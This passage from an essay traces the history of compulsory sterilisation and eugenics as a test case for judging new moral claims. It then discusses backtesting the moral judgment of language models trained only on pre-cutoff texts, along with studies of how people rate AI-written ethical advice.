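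Virginia passed a sterilisation law in 1924 and tested it in court on Carrie Buck, a young woman in one of its institutions. Her foster parents had called her feeble-minded after their nephew raped her and she became pregnant. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote of Buck, her mother and her baby daughter that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". The daughter, Vivian, later made her school's honour roll, and died at eight. More than thirty states eventually passed sterilisation laws, and surgeons sterilised about 60,000 people under these laws, two-thirds of them women. Virginia sterilised more than 7,000 people and did not stop until 1979.

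Sweden passed its sterilisation law in 1934 with the support of nearly every party in parliament. A state inquiry later counted 63,000 sterilisations between 1935 and 1975. According to Läkartidningen's *Regering och riksdag var anmärkningsvärt passiva* (2000), the inquiry found that coercion dominated in the first twenty years and that most operations from the mid-1950s were voluntary. BioEdge (2025) treats almost all of the sterilisations as forced, which goes beyond the inquiry's findings. In Germany, eugenic measures that geneticists had supported opened the way to mass murder.

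### Supporters who saw themselves as pioneers

Many eugenicists thought they were ahead of their time. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) quotes the geneticist William Bateson, who predicted in 1909 that communities "more fully emancipated from tradition" would apply genetics to their own populations. At the London congress, Balfour spoke of a duty to convince the public that eugenics was one of the most pressing needs of the day.

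The Eugenics Education Society, which the social reformer Sybil Gotto had founded in 1907, organised the congress. Its members included doctors, lawyers, teachers, clergy and a significant number of women. The World League for Sexual Reform, founded in 1928, called in a single programme for equality between men and women, birth control and eugenic selection of births. Some supporters were on the left. J. B. S. Haldane, a geneticist who later became a Communist, credited the society with some good work but attacked those members who opposed spending on poor children, writing that it was a "curious policy" to fight the evils of economic inequality by perpetuating it.

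A reformer in 1912 who favoured votes for women and better public health would have found many of her allies in the eugenics movement. A new moral claim could therefore be wrong even when many of its supporters also backed good causes.

### The seven marks in 1912 and 1950

The claim tested here is that the state should prevent people it judges unfit from having children. The table gives the scores a well-informed observer might have reached around 1912, from the evidence and arguments available then, and again around 1950. Anyone scoring the claim today knows what happened later, and may find its early weaknesses easier to see than they were at the time.

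| Mark | Around 1912 | Around 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected facts | Apparently yes | No, its own claims had failed |
| Tested forecasts | None yet | Failed on declining intelligence |
| Consistency | Apparently yes | Weak |
| Testimony of the affected | Absent | Very little, and mostly hostile |
| One-way change | Apparently yes | No |
| Independent convergence | Apparently strong | Weak |
| Resistance to rival explanation | Weak | Weak |

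In 1912 eugenicists could appeal to new facts. Earlier reformers had hoped that better schooling and hygiene would improve each generation's inborn abilities, but many biologists no longer believed that parents pass on what they acquire during life. Reginald Punnett, a Cambridge geneticist who spoke at the congress, had written in his 1905 textbook that "education is to man what manure is to the pea". The biology was partly right, but the conclusion did not follow, because children can go to school themselves even if they do not inherit their parents' schooling.

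Eugenicists also argued from consistency, and Holmes later put the argument most clearly. The state could already conscript its best citizens and send them to die, and it could compel vaccination, so he thought it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people he considered a burden. But vaccination gives some protection to the person compelled to have it, whereas forced sterilisation harms the person sterilised solely for the benefit of others. Virginia's law also covered only people in institutions, although people outside could pass on the same conditions.

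Educated people were joining the eugenics movement, and few were leaving it. Experts in several countries agreed that feeble-mindedness was hereditary, but many of them relied on the same source, the American psychologist Henry Goddard. He published family trees that seemed to show feeble-mindedness passing down the generations in a simple pattern. The Harvard geneticist Edward East cited him in 1917, Punnett built on East's work the same year, and the British statistician R. A. Fisher used Goddard's data in 1924. Later research found bias, embellishment and fabrication in Goddard's work. An observer in 1912 could not have known this, but could have checked whether the experts had separate evidence.

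The agreement also looked wider than it was because some doubters kept quiet. In 1915 the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan resigned from an American committee because it claimed more than the science could justify, but he explained this only in a private letter. Allen finds little published criticism before 1925, and most of it appeared in academic journals. Eugenics would have looked mainly like respectable science to a reader of the time, and a language model trained only on texts from those years would have learned to describe it that way.

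### What eugenics lacked from the beginning

The people whom eugenicists wanted to sterilise had almost no voice in the debate. Their diagnosis disqualified them, because an objection from someone labelled feeble-minded could seem like a symptom. Researchers often did not speak to the people they classified. In 1916 Anna Wendt Finlayson, a fieldworker for the Eugenics Record Office in New York state, described a Pennsylvania man named William Dack as "peculiar" and not very intelligent. Dack had died almost fifty years earlier, so she relied on what old neighbours remembered. Her office used such descriptions to draw family trees.

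An observer in 1912 could have seen that this testimony was missing. It would have been harder to know what the sterilised would say, since they had not organised a revolt or published memoirs as enslaved people had. In Sweden their testimony came very late. The newspaper article *Rasren i välfärden* complained in 1997 that even the latest schoolbooks did not mention the sterilisations. A fierce press debate followed, and the government set up an inquiry, 1997 års steriliseringsutredning. Its final report, *Steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige 1935* (2000), included interviews. Läkartidningen reports that many people had felt deeply violated. According to Forum för levande historia, a Swedish public agency, nearly 2,000 people received 175,000 kronor each because the state had sterilised them under compulsion or something close to it.

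Self-interest could also explain the movement's appeal. Eugenicists came largely from the professional classes, which in their theory had the best heredity. Their early successes in Britain included tax relief for parents, which made it cheaper for professional families to have more children. And unlike the Sheffield cutlers, who had opposed the slave trade at some cost to themselves, eugenicists supported a measure they could expect never to undergo. Their self-interest does not prove that they were insincere or wrong.

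### The dissenters

Some critics had already published specific objections to eugenic research. In 1913 David Heron, who worked at the Galton Laboratory in London, examined the American research on mental defect. He found that the studies used data collected to suit a theory, contradicted themselves and drew conclusions "not justified by the data". Sometimes the text did not match the tables. K. L. Kenrick, a British writer, argued in 1914 that feeble-mindedness was too vague a category to study. The anthropologist Franz Boas complained in 1916 that eugenicists assumed most traits were hereditary without first finding out which ones were.

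Heron did not oppose eugenics, and he feared that careless work would discredit it. That makes his criticism better evidence, because he had no wish to find fault with the field. But it also limited what he could achieve, and Spencer and Paul (2000) call the result a failure in the title of their article, *The failure of a scientific critique*. Heron attacked the evidence for one theory of inheritance but did not challenge the aim of selective breeding.

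Other critics rejected the aim as well. The English journalist G. K. Chesterton published *Eugenics and Other Evils* in 1922 but had written much of it before the First World War. He objected that the British law on feeble-mindedness was so loosely worded that officials could use it against a sulky tramp or a shy labourer. This was close to Kenrick's point, and people could see it without training in genetics. Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* notes that the Catholic Church opposed eugenics from the beginning. In 1930 Pope Pius XI condemned compulsory sterilisation, arguing that the state has no direct power over the bodies of people who have committed no crime.

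Pierce Butler, a conservative and a devout Catholic, was the only justice to vote against sterilising Carrie Buck. His vote shows that a judge with the same evidence could disagree. He wrote no opinion explaining his reasons, though people often assume that his faith decided his vote.

A progressive of the time had some excuse for ignoring these critics, because they resembled the defenders of custom who had opposed earlier improvements. The Pope's letter of 1930 also condemned contraception, and Butler voted against many economic reforms. But Chesterton's objection and the Pope's did not depend on their other views, and an observer who judged the arguments separately from the people making them would have learned from both.

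Not all the dissenters were traditionalists. In 1911, the First Universal Races Congress drew 2,100 people to the University of London to discuss how to improve relations between races. The eugenics congress a year later is better known, but fewer than half as many delegates attended.

### What the evidence showed by 1950

Much of the later scientific dispute was about how quickly sterilisation could work. Many eugenicists believed that feeble-mindedness came from a single recessive gene, which affects only people who inherit a copy from both parents. Let q be the recessive form's share of all copies of the gene in the population. If people mate at random, a fraction q² of the population shows the trait, and 2q(1 − q) carries one copy without showing it. If nobody with the trait has children, the recessive form's share falls to q/(1 + q) in the next generation and to q/(1 + nq) after n generations.

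East had estimated that 3 people in 1,000 were feeble-minded, which puts the gene's frequency, q, at about 0.055. In 1917 Punnett calculated that sterilising the feeble-minded would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years, to reduce that proportion to 1 in 100,000. It would take so long because nearly all copies of the gene are in healthy carriers, who would not be sterilised. On East's figure, about one person in ten would have been a carrier. A consistent eugenicist would have had to limit carriers' reproduction too, including in many respectable families. Punnett wanted to identify carriers and do so.

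The mathematician G. H. Hardy helped Punnett with the calculation. Hardy (1908) had already shown that under random mating the proportions of genetic types stay stable from one generation to the next, so someone could have worked out the 8,000-year figure before the London congress met.

Fisher replied in 1924 that sterilisation would reduce feeble-mindedness by 17.4 per cent in one generation and by more than 40 per cent in three. The formula gives these figures if one person in 100 initially has the trait. At East's lower rate, feeble-mindedness would fall by about 10 per cent in the first generation. Fisher added that feeble-minded people tended to marry one another, which would concentrate the gene and speed up its removal. The Eugenics Society, formerly the Eugenics Education Society, distributed thousands of copies of his article, but in 1931 the House of Commons rejected the society's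 sterilisation bill by 167 votes to 89.

Punnett and Fisher could both be right, since a method can have some effect in one generation and still take millennia to finish. A more serious problem was that both assumed feeble-mindedness was mostly inherited. Lionel Penrose, a doctor and geneticist, studied 1,280 patients at Colchester and reported in 1938 that mental deficiency had many causes, some genetic and some environmental. He later used Fisher's statistical methods to argue that resemblance between parents and children was weaker evidence of heredity than people had supposed. He concluded that a slight improvement in living conditions could easily outweigh any effect of differences in birth rates.

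The evidence also went against the eugenicists' forecast of national decline. Researchers tested nearly all eleven-year-olds in Scotland in 1932 and again in 1947, and the average score rose slightly. The later children may have been more used to tests, so the result does not rule out a small genetic decline hidden by better conditions. But the deterioration eugenicists had warned of did not appear in the test scores, where they had expected to find it.

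By then some supporters had changed sides. Goddard withdrew his claims about heredity and mental ability, and so did Carl Brigham, a psychologist who had argued that recent immigrants to America were less intelligent. Others never changed their views. In 1948 Fisher wrote a reference for a geneticist who had worked with the Nazis, and said the Nazis had "sincerely wished to benefit the German racial stock". Eugenics also still had a respectable audience. In *Genetics, Medicine, And Practical Eugenics*, Fraser Roberts and Slater (1948) told readers of the *Eugenics Review* that single genes cause many definite abnormalities but rarely explain differences between normal people.

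Better science therefore did not simply end eugenics. The historian Diane Paul describes the view that it did as once conventional, and Aylward and colleagues reject it, noting that sterilisation programmes in the United States and Canada continued after the war. According to Eugenics Archive, American programmes went on until their association with Nazi Germany discredited them. Even this discrediting was slow, given how long programmes in Virginia and Sweden continued.

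### Whether the condemnation is only the winners' verdict

The circularity objection applies to eugenics too, because people today learned to regard it with horror in societies that had defeated Nazi Germany. The Nazis' support for eugenics does not by itself make it wrong, since they were also fond of animals, and fondness for animals isn't wrong.

The factual part of the case against eugenics does not depend on which side won. Eugenicists claimed to be doing science and accepted its standards, but their work did not meet them. Heron, who shared their aims, found their data unreliable. Penrose, a critic of eugenics, used methods that the eugenicist Fisher had invented. In 1924 Joseph Gilman, who taught business administration at Pittsburgh, examined figures that the eugenicist Harry Laughlin had presented to Congress as evidence that immigrants from southern and eastern Europe were unusually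 criminal. He found that Laughlin had compared the prison population of 1921 with the census of 1910, and had not allowed for the fact that immigrants were more often young men. Laughlin could not dismiss such errors as a difference in values.

The moral part is harder to vindicate. Some conditions really are hereditary, such as Huntington's disease, which destroys the mind and body in middle age and passes to about half the children of anyone who has it. Sterilising people with Huntington's would reduce the disease, so nobody can reject the policy for getting the genetics wrong. Most people today would still reject it because they think the state has no right to sterilise anyone.

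Scholars disagree about how much of the old policy rested on bad facts and how much on different values. In *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics*, Buchanan uses coercive eugenics to argue that ethics should examine the institutions that tell people whom to believe. One reader, in an online discussion of the paper, summarises him as saying that people did consider the rights of those they sterilised, but discounted those rights for bogus reasons supplied by bogus experts. If so, better facts might have been enough to prevent the policy. In the same discussion, the philosopher Stephen Kershnar objects that Buchanan has not shown that better institutions would have prevented the mistake. Kershnar thinks the policy was wrong because it was coercive, yet he defends sterilising people with severe cognitive disabilities, who he thinks cannot consent to pregnancy. Academic defences of eugenics still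 appear, and the philosopher Robert Wilson complains that a recent one contains no positive argument for it.

Even so, critics of compulsory sterilisation could start from what its supporters had granted. Holmes called it a sacrifice, which concedes that the person loses something of value. The British campaigners of 1931 asked only for voluntary sterilisation, so they accepted, at least in public, that consent mattered. In 1942 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down an Oklahoma law under which the state wanted to sterilise Jack Skinner, who had been convicted of stealing chickens and of two robberies. The law exempted embezzlers, and the Court ruled against it because it treated similar offenders differently. The judgment left *Buck v. Bell* standing, and it did not show that a law covering embezzlers too would have been acceptable. An argument from consistency can defeat a particular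 law without settling what the state may do.

### How eugenics differed from abolition

Counting marks of progress would have wrongly favoured eugenics in 1912 over abolition in 1750. Abolitionists could then point to little besides shared beliefs, escapes and revolts, while eugenicists seemed to have new facts, a stream of converts and agreement among experts in many countries.

Abolition and eugenics differed most clearly in the testimony of the people affected. Enslaved people had made it plain that they rejected slavery, whereas most eugenicists did not ask the people they proposed to act on, having declared them unfit to judge. Planters also protested against their losses from abolition, but they could argue their case in Parliament, which compensated them. Carrie Buck had no comparable influence over the people who decided her case.

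Resistance to rival explanation also separated abolition from eugenics, because abolition cost many of its British supporters money, while eugenics flattered its supporters and required little of them. Consistency separated them too, once someone looked closely at the arguments. The Germantown settlers asked slaveholders to accept a rule that protected everyone, themselves included, but few eugenicists offered to let officials decide whether their own families were fit to have children.

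Eugenics also depended more on factual claims than abolition did. The moral case for abolition still held after the free-labour forecast failed, but very little of the case for sterilising Carrie Buck remained once the claims about heredity had failed.

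## Language models trained only on old texts

Developers can choose which texts an AI system learns from, so they might be able to test how its moral judgment would have done in 1750, which no one can do for a reformer alive today. Suppose they trained a system only on texts from before 1750 and asked it about slavery and the position of women. If it often picked the reforms that people still endorse, that would be some reason to take its judgment on new questions seriously. Financial modellers call this kind of test a backtest. They try a method on past cases whose outcomes they know but leave out of the data the method uses.

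### Advice for Archimedes

In *Archimedes’s Chronophone* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, imagines a telephone to the Greek mathematician Archimedes that transmits the way of thinking behind a message instead of the words. A caller who recommends votes for women because her society approves of them is only repeating what her own culture considers wise. Archimedes therefore hears what his culture considers wise, which is to install a virtuous tyrant such as Hiero II of Syracuse.

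Careful argument also fails if the caller has already decided on the conclusion. If she builds a philosophical case for equality before the law by looking for arguments that support her own era's view, Archimedes hears an equally careful case for the privileges of wealthy male landowners, which was the view of his era. Yudkowsky points out that the first people to turn against slavery cannot have done so by searching for arguments against it, because anyone who wants such arguments has already turned against it. Woolman fits this description, since he began with only unease.

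If a caller has seriously questioned her own culture's methods and describes those doubts, Archimedes will hear doubts about his own culture's methods. Yudkowsky's rule is that Archimedes can hear something non-obvious only if the caller says something that is not obvious today. One reader proposed telling Archimedes about the rights of plants, which would satisfy the rule but also shows that an unusual idea need not be correct.

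Another reader objected that the device could not work, because a modern line of thought has no single ancient counterpart. Language models partly avoid this problem, because developers can apply the same training procedure to older texts and ask the resulting model the same questions. If a system condemns slavery only because most of its training texts do, the same procedure applied to ancient texts would produce one that defends slavery.

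### ProgressGym

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe *ProgressGym* as the first attempt to bring history into research on giving AI systems human values. They worried that systems trained on present opinion would reinforce it and so make today's moral mistakes permanent. They wanted to build systems that learn how moral views change.

The team collected 38 gigabytes of text from the years 1221 to 2022, almost all of it in English. For each of the nine centuries, they retrained a smaller and a larger version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, on that century's text. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of those centuries.

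The team measured each model's values with 5,104 questions. One was whether a student who missed an assignment should invent a family tragedy to get a second chance. Others were about loyalty to a group or the origin of the universe. The team used the answers to score each model on 19 dimensions, covering moral rules, values and views of the world. It then compared models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores have the same proportions and falls as those proportions diverge.

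In each task an AI model moves through the centuries, learning from the answers of the stand-ins:

- *Following:* the AI model should match the values of the current century.
- *Predicting:* it should match the values of later centuries, which it has not yet seen.
- *Co-evolving:* its answers also retrain the stand-ins, and the score depends on how close their values come to those of later centuries.

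The team tried two simple approaches. One retrains the AI model on each century's answers as they arrive. The other projects the trend forward and trains the model on the projected answers. For example, if the stand-ins preferred one answer in the sixteenth century (scored −1) and its opposite in the seventeenth (+1), a straight line through these scores gives +3 for the eighteenth, a strong preference for the newer answer. The table shows the smaller models' scores under direct preference optimisation, the training method that generally worked better.

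| Task | Maximum | Keeping up with each century | Straight-line projection | Curved projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 8 | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.68 |
| Predicting | 45 | 31.68 | 31.33 | 30.07 |
| Co-evolving | 45 | 36.65 | 36.54 | 38.96 |

Projecting the trend did not improve prediction here. It helped only in the co-evolving task, and only when the projection was curved. Under the other training method, however, the curved projection predicted better than keeping up, so the comparison is unsettled. Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory.

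Even a high score would be weak evidence that a method tracks moral change, because the stand-ins for different centuries gave similar answers to basic moral questions. The team acknowledges that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. Llama 3 had also been trained on much of the modern internet before any of this older text, and another modern model had cleaned the old texts and put them into modern English. When asked about God and the king, the thirteenth-century model gave an answer that sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval person: "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God".

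Retraining a modern model may never fully remove this problem. For *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) retrained a modern model on passages from 1905 to 1914. A program that estimates when a text was written did not distinguish the model's prose from genuine writing of the period. But when expert readers had to pick the genuine old passage from four, they chose it 56 per cent of the time and the retrained model's passage 30 per cent. The researchers tentatively concluded that a reliable model of the past may have to be trained on old texts from the start.

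ProgressGym also rewards methods for coming close to later values, whatever those values are. Qiu and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming in advance which direction is progress. As a result, a method that predicted in 1900 the coming enthusiasm for eugenics would have gained points for it.

The more recent *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) has the same limitation. It tests whether language models can forecast answers to the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972. In one example, a model receives the share of people who said same-sex relations are not wrong at all, which rose from 11 per cent in 1973 to 62 per cent in 2021, and must predict the 2024 figure. Ghenis compares the models' forecasts with simple statistical ones. The models' training ended before the survey data came out, which guards against memorised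 answers better than ProgressGym does. But the survey moved from face-to-face interviews largely to the web after 2020, so some of the change in answers may come from the new survey method.

### Models with a cutoff date

A vintage model is a language model trained only on texts written before a set date. In a talk titled *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans suggested training a model on texts up to 2019 and checking how well it forecast the course of the COVID-19 pandemic, or training one on texts up to 1600 and seeing whether it could arrive at Newton's laws. He was interested mainly in forecasting and invention, but the method could also apply to moral questions.

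Several teams have since built models with much earlier cutoffs. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth describe Ranke-4B, a family of models from Zurich, in *History LLMs*. They argue that a modern model cannot forget what happened later, just as a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the Second World War. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that the Ranke models learned from 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Testers can compare these models to see whether the answer to a moral question changes with the cutoff.

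Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, the largest widely discussed vintage model, in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Luo and colleagues followed in June with TypewriterLM, whose cutoff is 1913. They compared several vintage models and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, on easy multiple-choice science questions.

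| Model | Training text | Parameters (billions) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 | 30.3 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.3 | 33.9 |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7 |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 | 43.3 |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 | 77.4 |

Some of the questions assume knowledge that nobody had at the time, so the scores understate the older models' abilities. Even so, these models are far weaker than current AI systems. If one gives a poor moral argument, the cause may be a lack of general ability rather than a flaw in the method.

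All of these models except *Lüshi-1840* (2026) learned mainly from English. *Lüshi-1840* is a model of Classical Chinese with a knowledge cutoff, and its makers intend it for research on historical language. Models trained on separate traditions could give better evidence of independent convergence than several models trained on the same English libraries.

### Leaks, modern teachers and missing voices

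Later knowledge has leaked into the old texts. An old book may carry a modern introduction, or a library may have recorded the wrong date. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, which came after its cutoff. The released version has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet its answers also call a second world war unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and penny novels, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. A model that is wrong about one later event may therefore still have leaked knowledge of another.

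Moral leakage would be harder to notice than a wrong date. If a modern preface to an old text calls slavery an abomination, a model might learn that judgment without learning any fact that would reveal its source.

Modern influence also enters after the main training, when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues began this stage with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and other old reference books. They then had Claude, a modern AI system made by Anthropic, rate talkie's answers, and trained talkie toward the higher-rated ones. Claude was supposed to judge how well talkie followed instructions, but it could also have favoured answers that sound decent to a modern reader. The team admits that this stage shapes talkie's behaviour anachronistically. Afterwards, the smaller version answered in the bulleted style of a modern chatbot.

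Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by building TypewriterLM's practice answers only from words in old source passages and a short list of common words such as "the". This is a considerable improvement, but Claude still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and another modern model helped choose which answers to keep.

The surviving texts also come mostly from privileged people. A historian who tested talkie before its release asked 70 copies of it about their age, profession and home. According to *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the answers overwhelmingly described well-off men, surprisingly often in London. He also asked 100 copies what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. So a tester cannot treat talkie's views as those of 1930, because they mix more than a century of opinion, including arguments that most people had dropped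 by then.

*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, adds that compressing many documents into one model may smooth out the differences between their writers. Equiano's life story is in the printed record, but most enslaved people left no writing, and a model that blends its sources may give little weight to the few who did. This is a serious problem for a moral test, because the mark of testimony of the affected would then be weakest in the cases where it matters most.

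### How to run a moral backtest

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a moral backtest of a vintage model. The closest experiment is in *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), where 240 people talked to either talkie or a modern model and guessed whether it would call various situations good, bad or neither. Those who talked to talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral than people today. The experiment measured how talkie's verdicts changed people's view of the past and did not test whether those verdicts were right.

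A real backtest would need a list of reform proposals that people made before the model's cutoff, and a later judgment of each. It could run as follows:

1. Historians take every proposal from a fixed source, such as all the petitions to Parliament in certain years. This keeps them from choosing only causes that later became famous.
2. They restate each proposal in the language of its time, once in favour and once against, because some models tend to agree with whatever they read.
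3. Other researchers decide which proposals later generations endorsed, using rules they wrote down beforehand.
4. The testers settle their instructions to the model on a few practice cases, and then put the remaining proposals to it without further changes.
5. The model says whether each proposal is right, and gives its reasons.

As the chronophone illustrates, testers have to fix the instructions in advance. A tester who keeps rewording them until the model condemns slavery has built that conclusion into the method. Testers should also ask the model what is right, not what will happen.

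The testers would also need comparisons. They could ask the model about events after its cutoff to detect leaks, and give it the proposals before and after its conversational training to see whether that training changed its verdicts. talkie-lm's *talkie-1930-13b* comes with a second model of the same design trained on the modern web. If the two models gave the same moral answers for the same reasons, the testers should suspect a leak.

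Researchers should also try a simple rule, such as "support whatever gives more people legal rights". If the model does no better than the rule, its reasoning has added nothing.

Choosing a period for each proposal is difficult because people may begin to treat something as a moral issue decades before laws change. *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly writers associated more than 20,000 concepts with moral words in American texts since the 1850s. Testers could use these estimates to pick proposals that few people had yet argued about. The estimates indicate when people began to treat a subject as a moral issue, but not which side was right.

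### An invented example

Suppose the historians collect 200 old proposals, 20 of which later generations endorsed. The model endorses 16 of those 20 and 18 of the other 180.

| | Later endorsed | Not later endorsed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model endorses | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| Model rejects | 4 | 162 | 166 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The model found 80 per cent of the good proposals and rejected 90 per cent of the others, but fewer than half of its endorsements were right (16 of 34, or 47 per cent).

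This happens because good proposals are rare. Let *b* be the share of proposals that deserve endorsement, *h* the share of those that the model endorses, and *f* the share of the rest that it endorses by mistake. The share of its endorsements that are right is then

*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

In the example, *b* is 0.1, *h* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.1, which gives 0.08/0.17, or about 0.47. If only one proposal in a hundred deserved endorsement, about one in thirteen of the same model's endorsements would be right. Nobody knows what *b* is for the moral claims an AI system might make today, so we cannot infer from a good score on old proposals how far to trust its next endorsement.

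Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The model is right on 178 of the 200 proposals, but a model that rejected every proposal, including abolition, would be right on 180.

The model in the example would still be useful for drawing up a list for people to examine, much as a medical screening test selects patients for a more reliable examination. It found 16 good proposals among the 34 it endorsed, while picking 34 at random would find between three and four on average. It could endorse no more than one of the 180 proposals that aren't good if it had to find the same 16 and be right in at least nine out of ten endorsements.

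Twenty good proposals is also a small sample. Even if the proposals were independent, finding 16 of the 20 would be compatible with a true success rate from about 58 to 92 per cent.

### Few revolutions and early dissenters

The 20 proposals would probably not be independent. Several might concern slavery and several more women's rights, and the same people often supported both causes with similar arguments. A model that had learned one good argument against slavery could get every proposal on slavery right. Counting movements would be fairer than counting proposals, but there have been only a few large movements.

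Developers could also adjust their method, deliberately or not, until it fits this handful of cases, since they all already know of famous ones such as abolition and women's suffrage. Testing on minor and forgotten proposals would help, but it is harder to establish how later generations judged them.

The training data of a model trained only on old texts may also already contain the right answer. With a cutoff of 1913, the data could include Wollstonecraft and Mill on women, and a Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840 could have been trained on scholars who condemned footbinding. Endorsing these views would not be a discovery, but it could still be an achievement. The same libraries hold many other dissenters who were wrong, and most educated readers of the time failed to tell the two groups apart, so a model that did so reliably would have done better than they did.

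To test whether a model could reach a dissenting moral view on its own, developers would have to remove texts expressing that view from its training data. Underwood and colleagues suggest a similar experiment, training models with and without a group of novels to see how those novels affected attitudes to marriage. This would be difficult for slavery, because its defenders described the arguments they were answering. Removing their replies as well would leave a distorted picture of the debate.

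The winners' arguments may also be over-represented among surviving texts. Evans remarks that there is "a shadow of the future on past data", because people preserve what they later care about. Libraries had more reason to keep and digitise antislavery pamphlets after abolition had won. A model could then favour the eventual winners because it had seen more of their writing. Testers could test for this by counting the surviving texts for each proposal and checking whether the model does equally well on causes that won but left little in print.

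### Today's opinion as the answer sheet

The backtest scores a model by whether later generations endorsed its proposals, so the circularity objection applies to it. A high score shows that the model, starting from old texts, tends to reach opinions that people hold today. If people today are wrong about something, a model that makes the same mistake scores higher.

This matters most for the 18 mistaken endorsements in the example. If the model had endorsed a Victorian proposal to stop killing animals for food, today's majority would count that as an error, but people in 2150 might not. The test therefore penalises a model for being right before the majority is, although people would consult such a system mainly to learn what they have missed. Gregory's sermon would have counted as a mistake by the standards of any century before the eighteenth.

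Testers can reduce this problem by asking about the factual claims behind a proposal as well as the proposal itself. They could ask a model trained on texts from before 1873 whether college would ruin women's health, and one with a cutoff of 1913 whether more children would die once women had the vote nationwide. They can score the answers against Howes's survey and Miller's mortality figures, without relying on what anyone now approves of.

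But good factual forecasts do not guarantee good moral judgment. In 1833, a model might have correctly predicted that freed workers would not outproduce slaves, and then advised Parliament against emancipation.

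## What is known about the moral judgment of today's AI systems

A moral backtest would not work on the AI systems that most people use, because those systems learned from texts that record how the old disputes ended. Researchers have instead asked people to rate the systems' moral advice, examined how the systems reason about moral cases, and measured how persuasive the systems are. None of this work tests whether a new moral claim is true, but some of it helps show how people might receive such a claim from an AI and whether the reasoning behind it would deserve attention.

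### Ratings of moral advice

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared undergraduates' answers to moral questions with those of GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. Sixty-eight students in an introductory philosophy course explained why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Some acts were harmful, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers picked the best student answer for each act and paired it with GPT-4's first answer. They showed the pairs to American adults without revealing the source of either answer, and analysed the choices of 286 people.

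Participants preferred GPT-4's answers to the student's on seven of the ten qualities. Scores for each quality ranged from −10, for always choosing GPT-4's answer, to +10, for always choosing the student's. The average was −2.96 for intelligence, −2.10 for agreement and −1.17 for virtue, so the preference was clear but far from total. There was no difference on compassion. Only seven participants guessed that some of the answers came from an AI. After the researchers told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, about 80 per cent identified it more than half the time.

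Hardly anyone thinks armed robbery is acceptable, so the study mostly measured how well GPT-4 explained verdicts that people already shared. GPT-4's answers were also longer, averaging 405 characters against 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference for GPT-4's answers to their style.

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with advice from an expert, Kwame Anthony Appiah. Appiah, whose account of honour explains the end of duelling, answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a column in The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 of these dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.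 GPT-4o used more moral and positive language, which could explain part of the difference. Scientific American quotes the researchers' conclusion that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". Ratings by the public cannot establish that, because people may like advice that an expert would fault.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, dealt with two of these problems. They used twenty Ethicist dilemmas that appeared after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have memorised Appiah's replies, and they gave it one of his replies to imitate so the two would sound alike. In a pilot study, people who did not know the source chose GPT-4's advice as more useful 57 per cent of the time. The eleven scholars and clergy who made the comparison chose it 55.5 per cent of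 the time, but eleven people are too few to show a preference either way.

In the main experiment, 642 people each took part in one of three conditions. Those who saw no advice said they would prefer it from an AI rather than a human expert for only 27.4 per cent of the dilemmas. The other two groups read advice from both, and found the AI's more useful in 46.8 per cent of cases when the sources were named and 53.7 per cent when they were hidden. The first figure is not strictly comparable with the others, because the first group was asked whose advice they would prefer and the others which advice was more useful. But the last two figures concern the same advice and question, so they show that people think somewhat less of advice when they know an AI wrote it.

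Ratings like these could therefore mislead, since people might dismiss a sound moral claim because it came from an AI, or accept a bad one because it was well written. Gregory's own congregation would probably have given his sermon against slavery low ratings.

### Performance and competence

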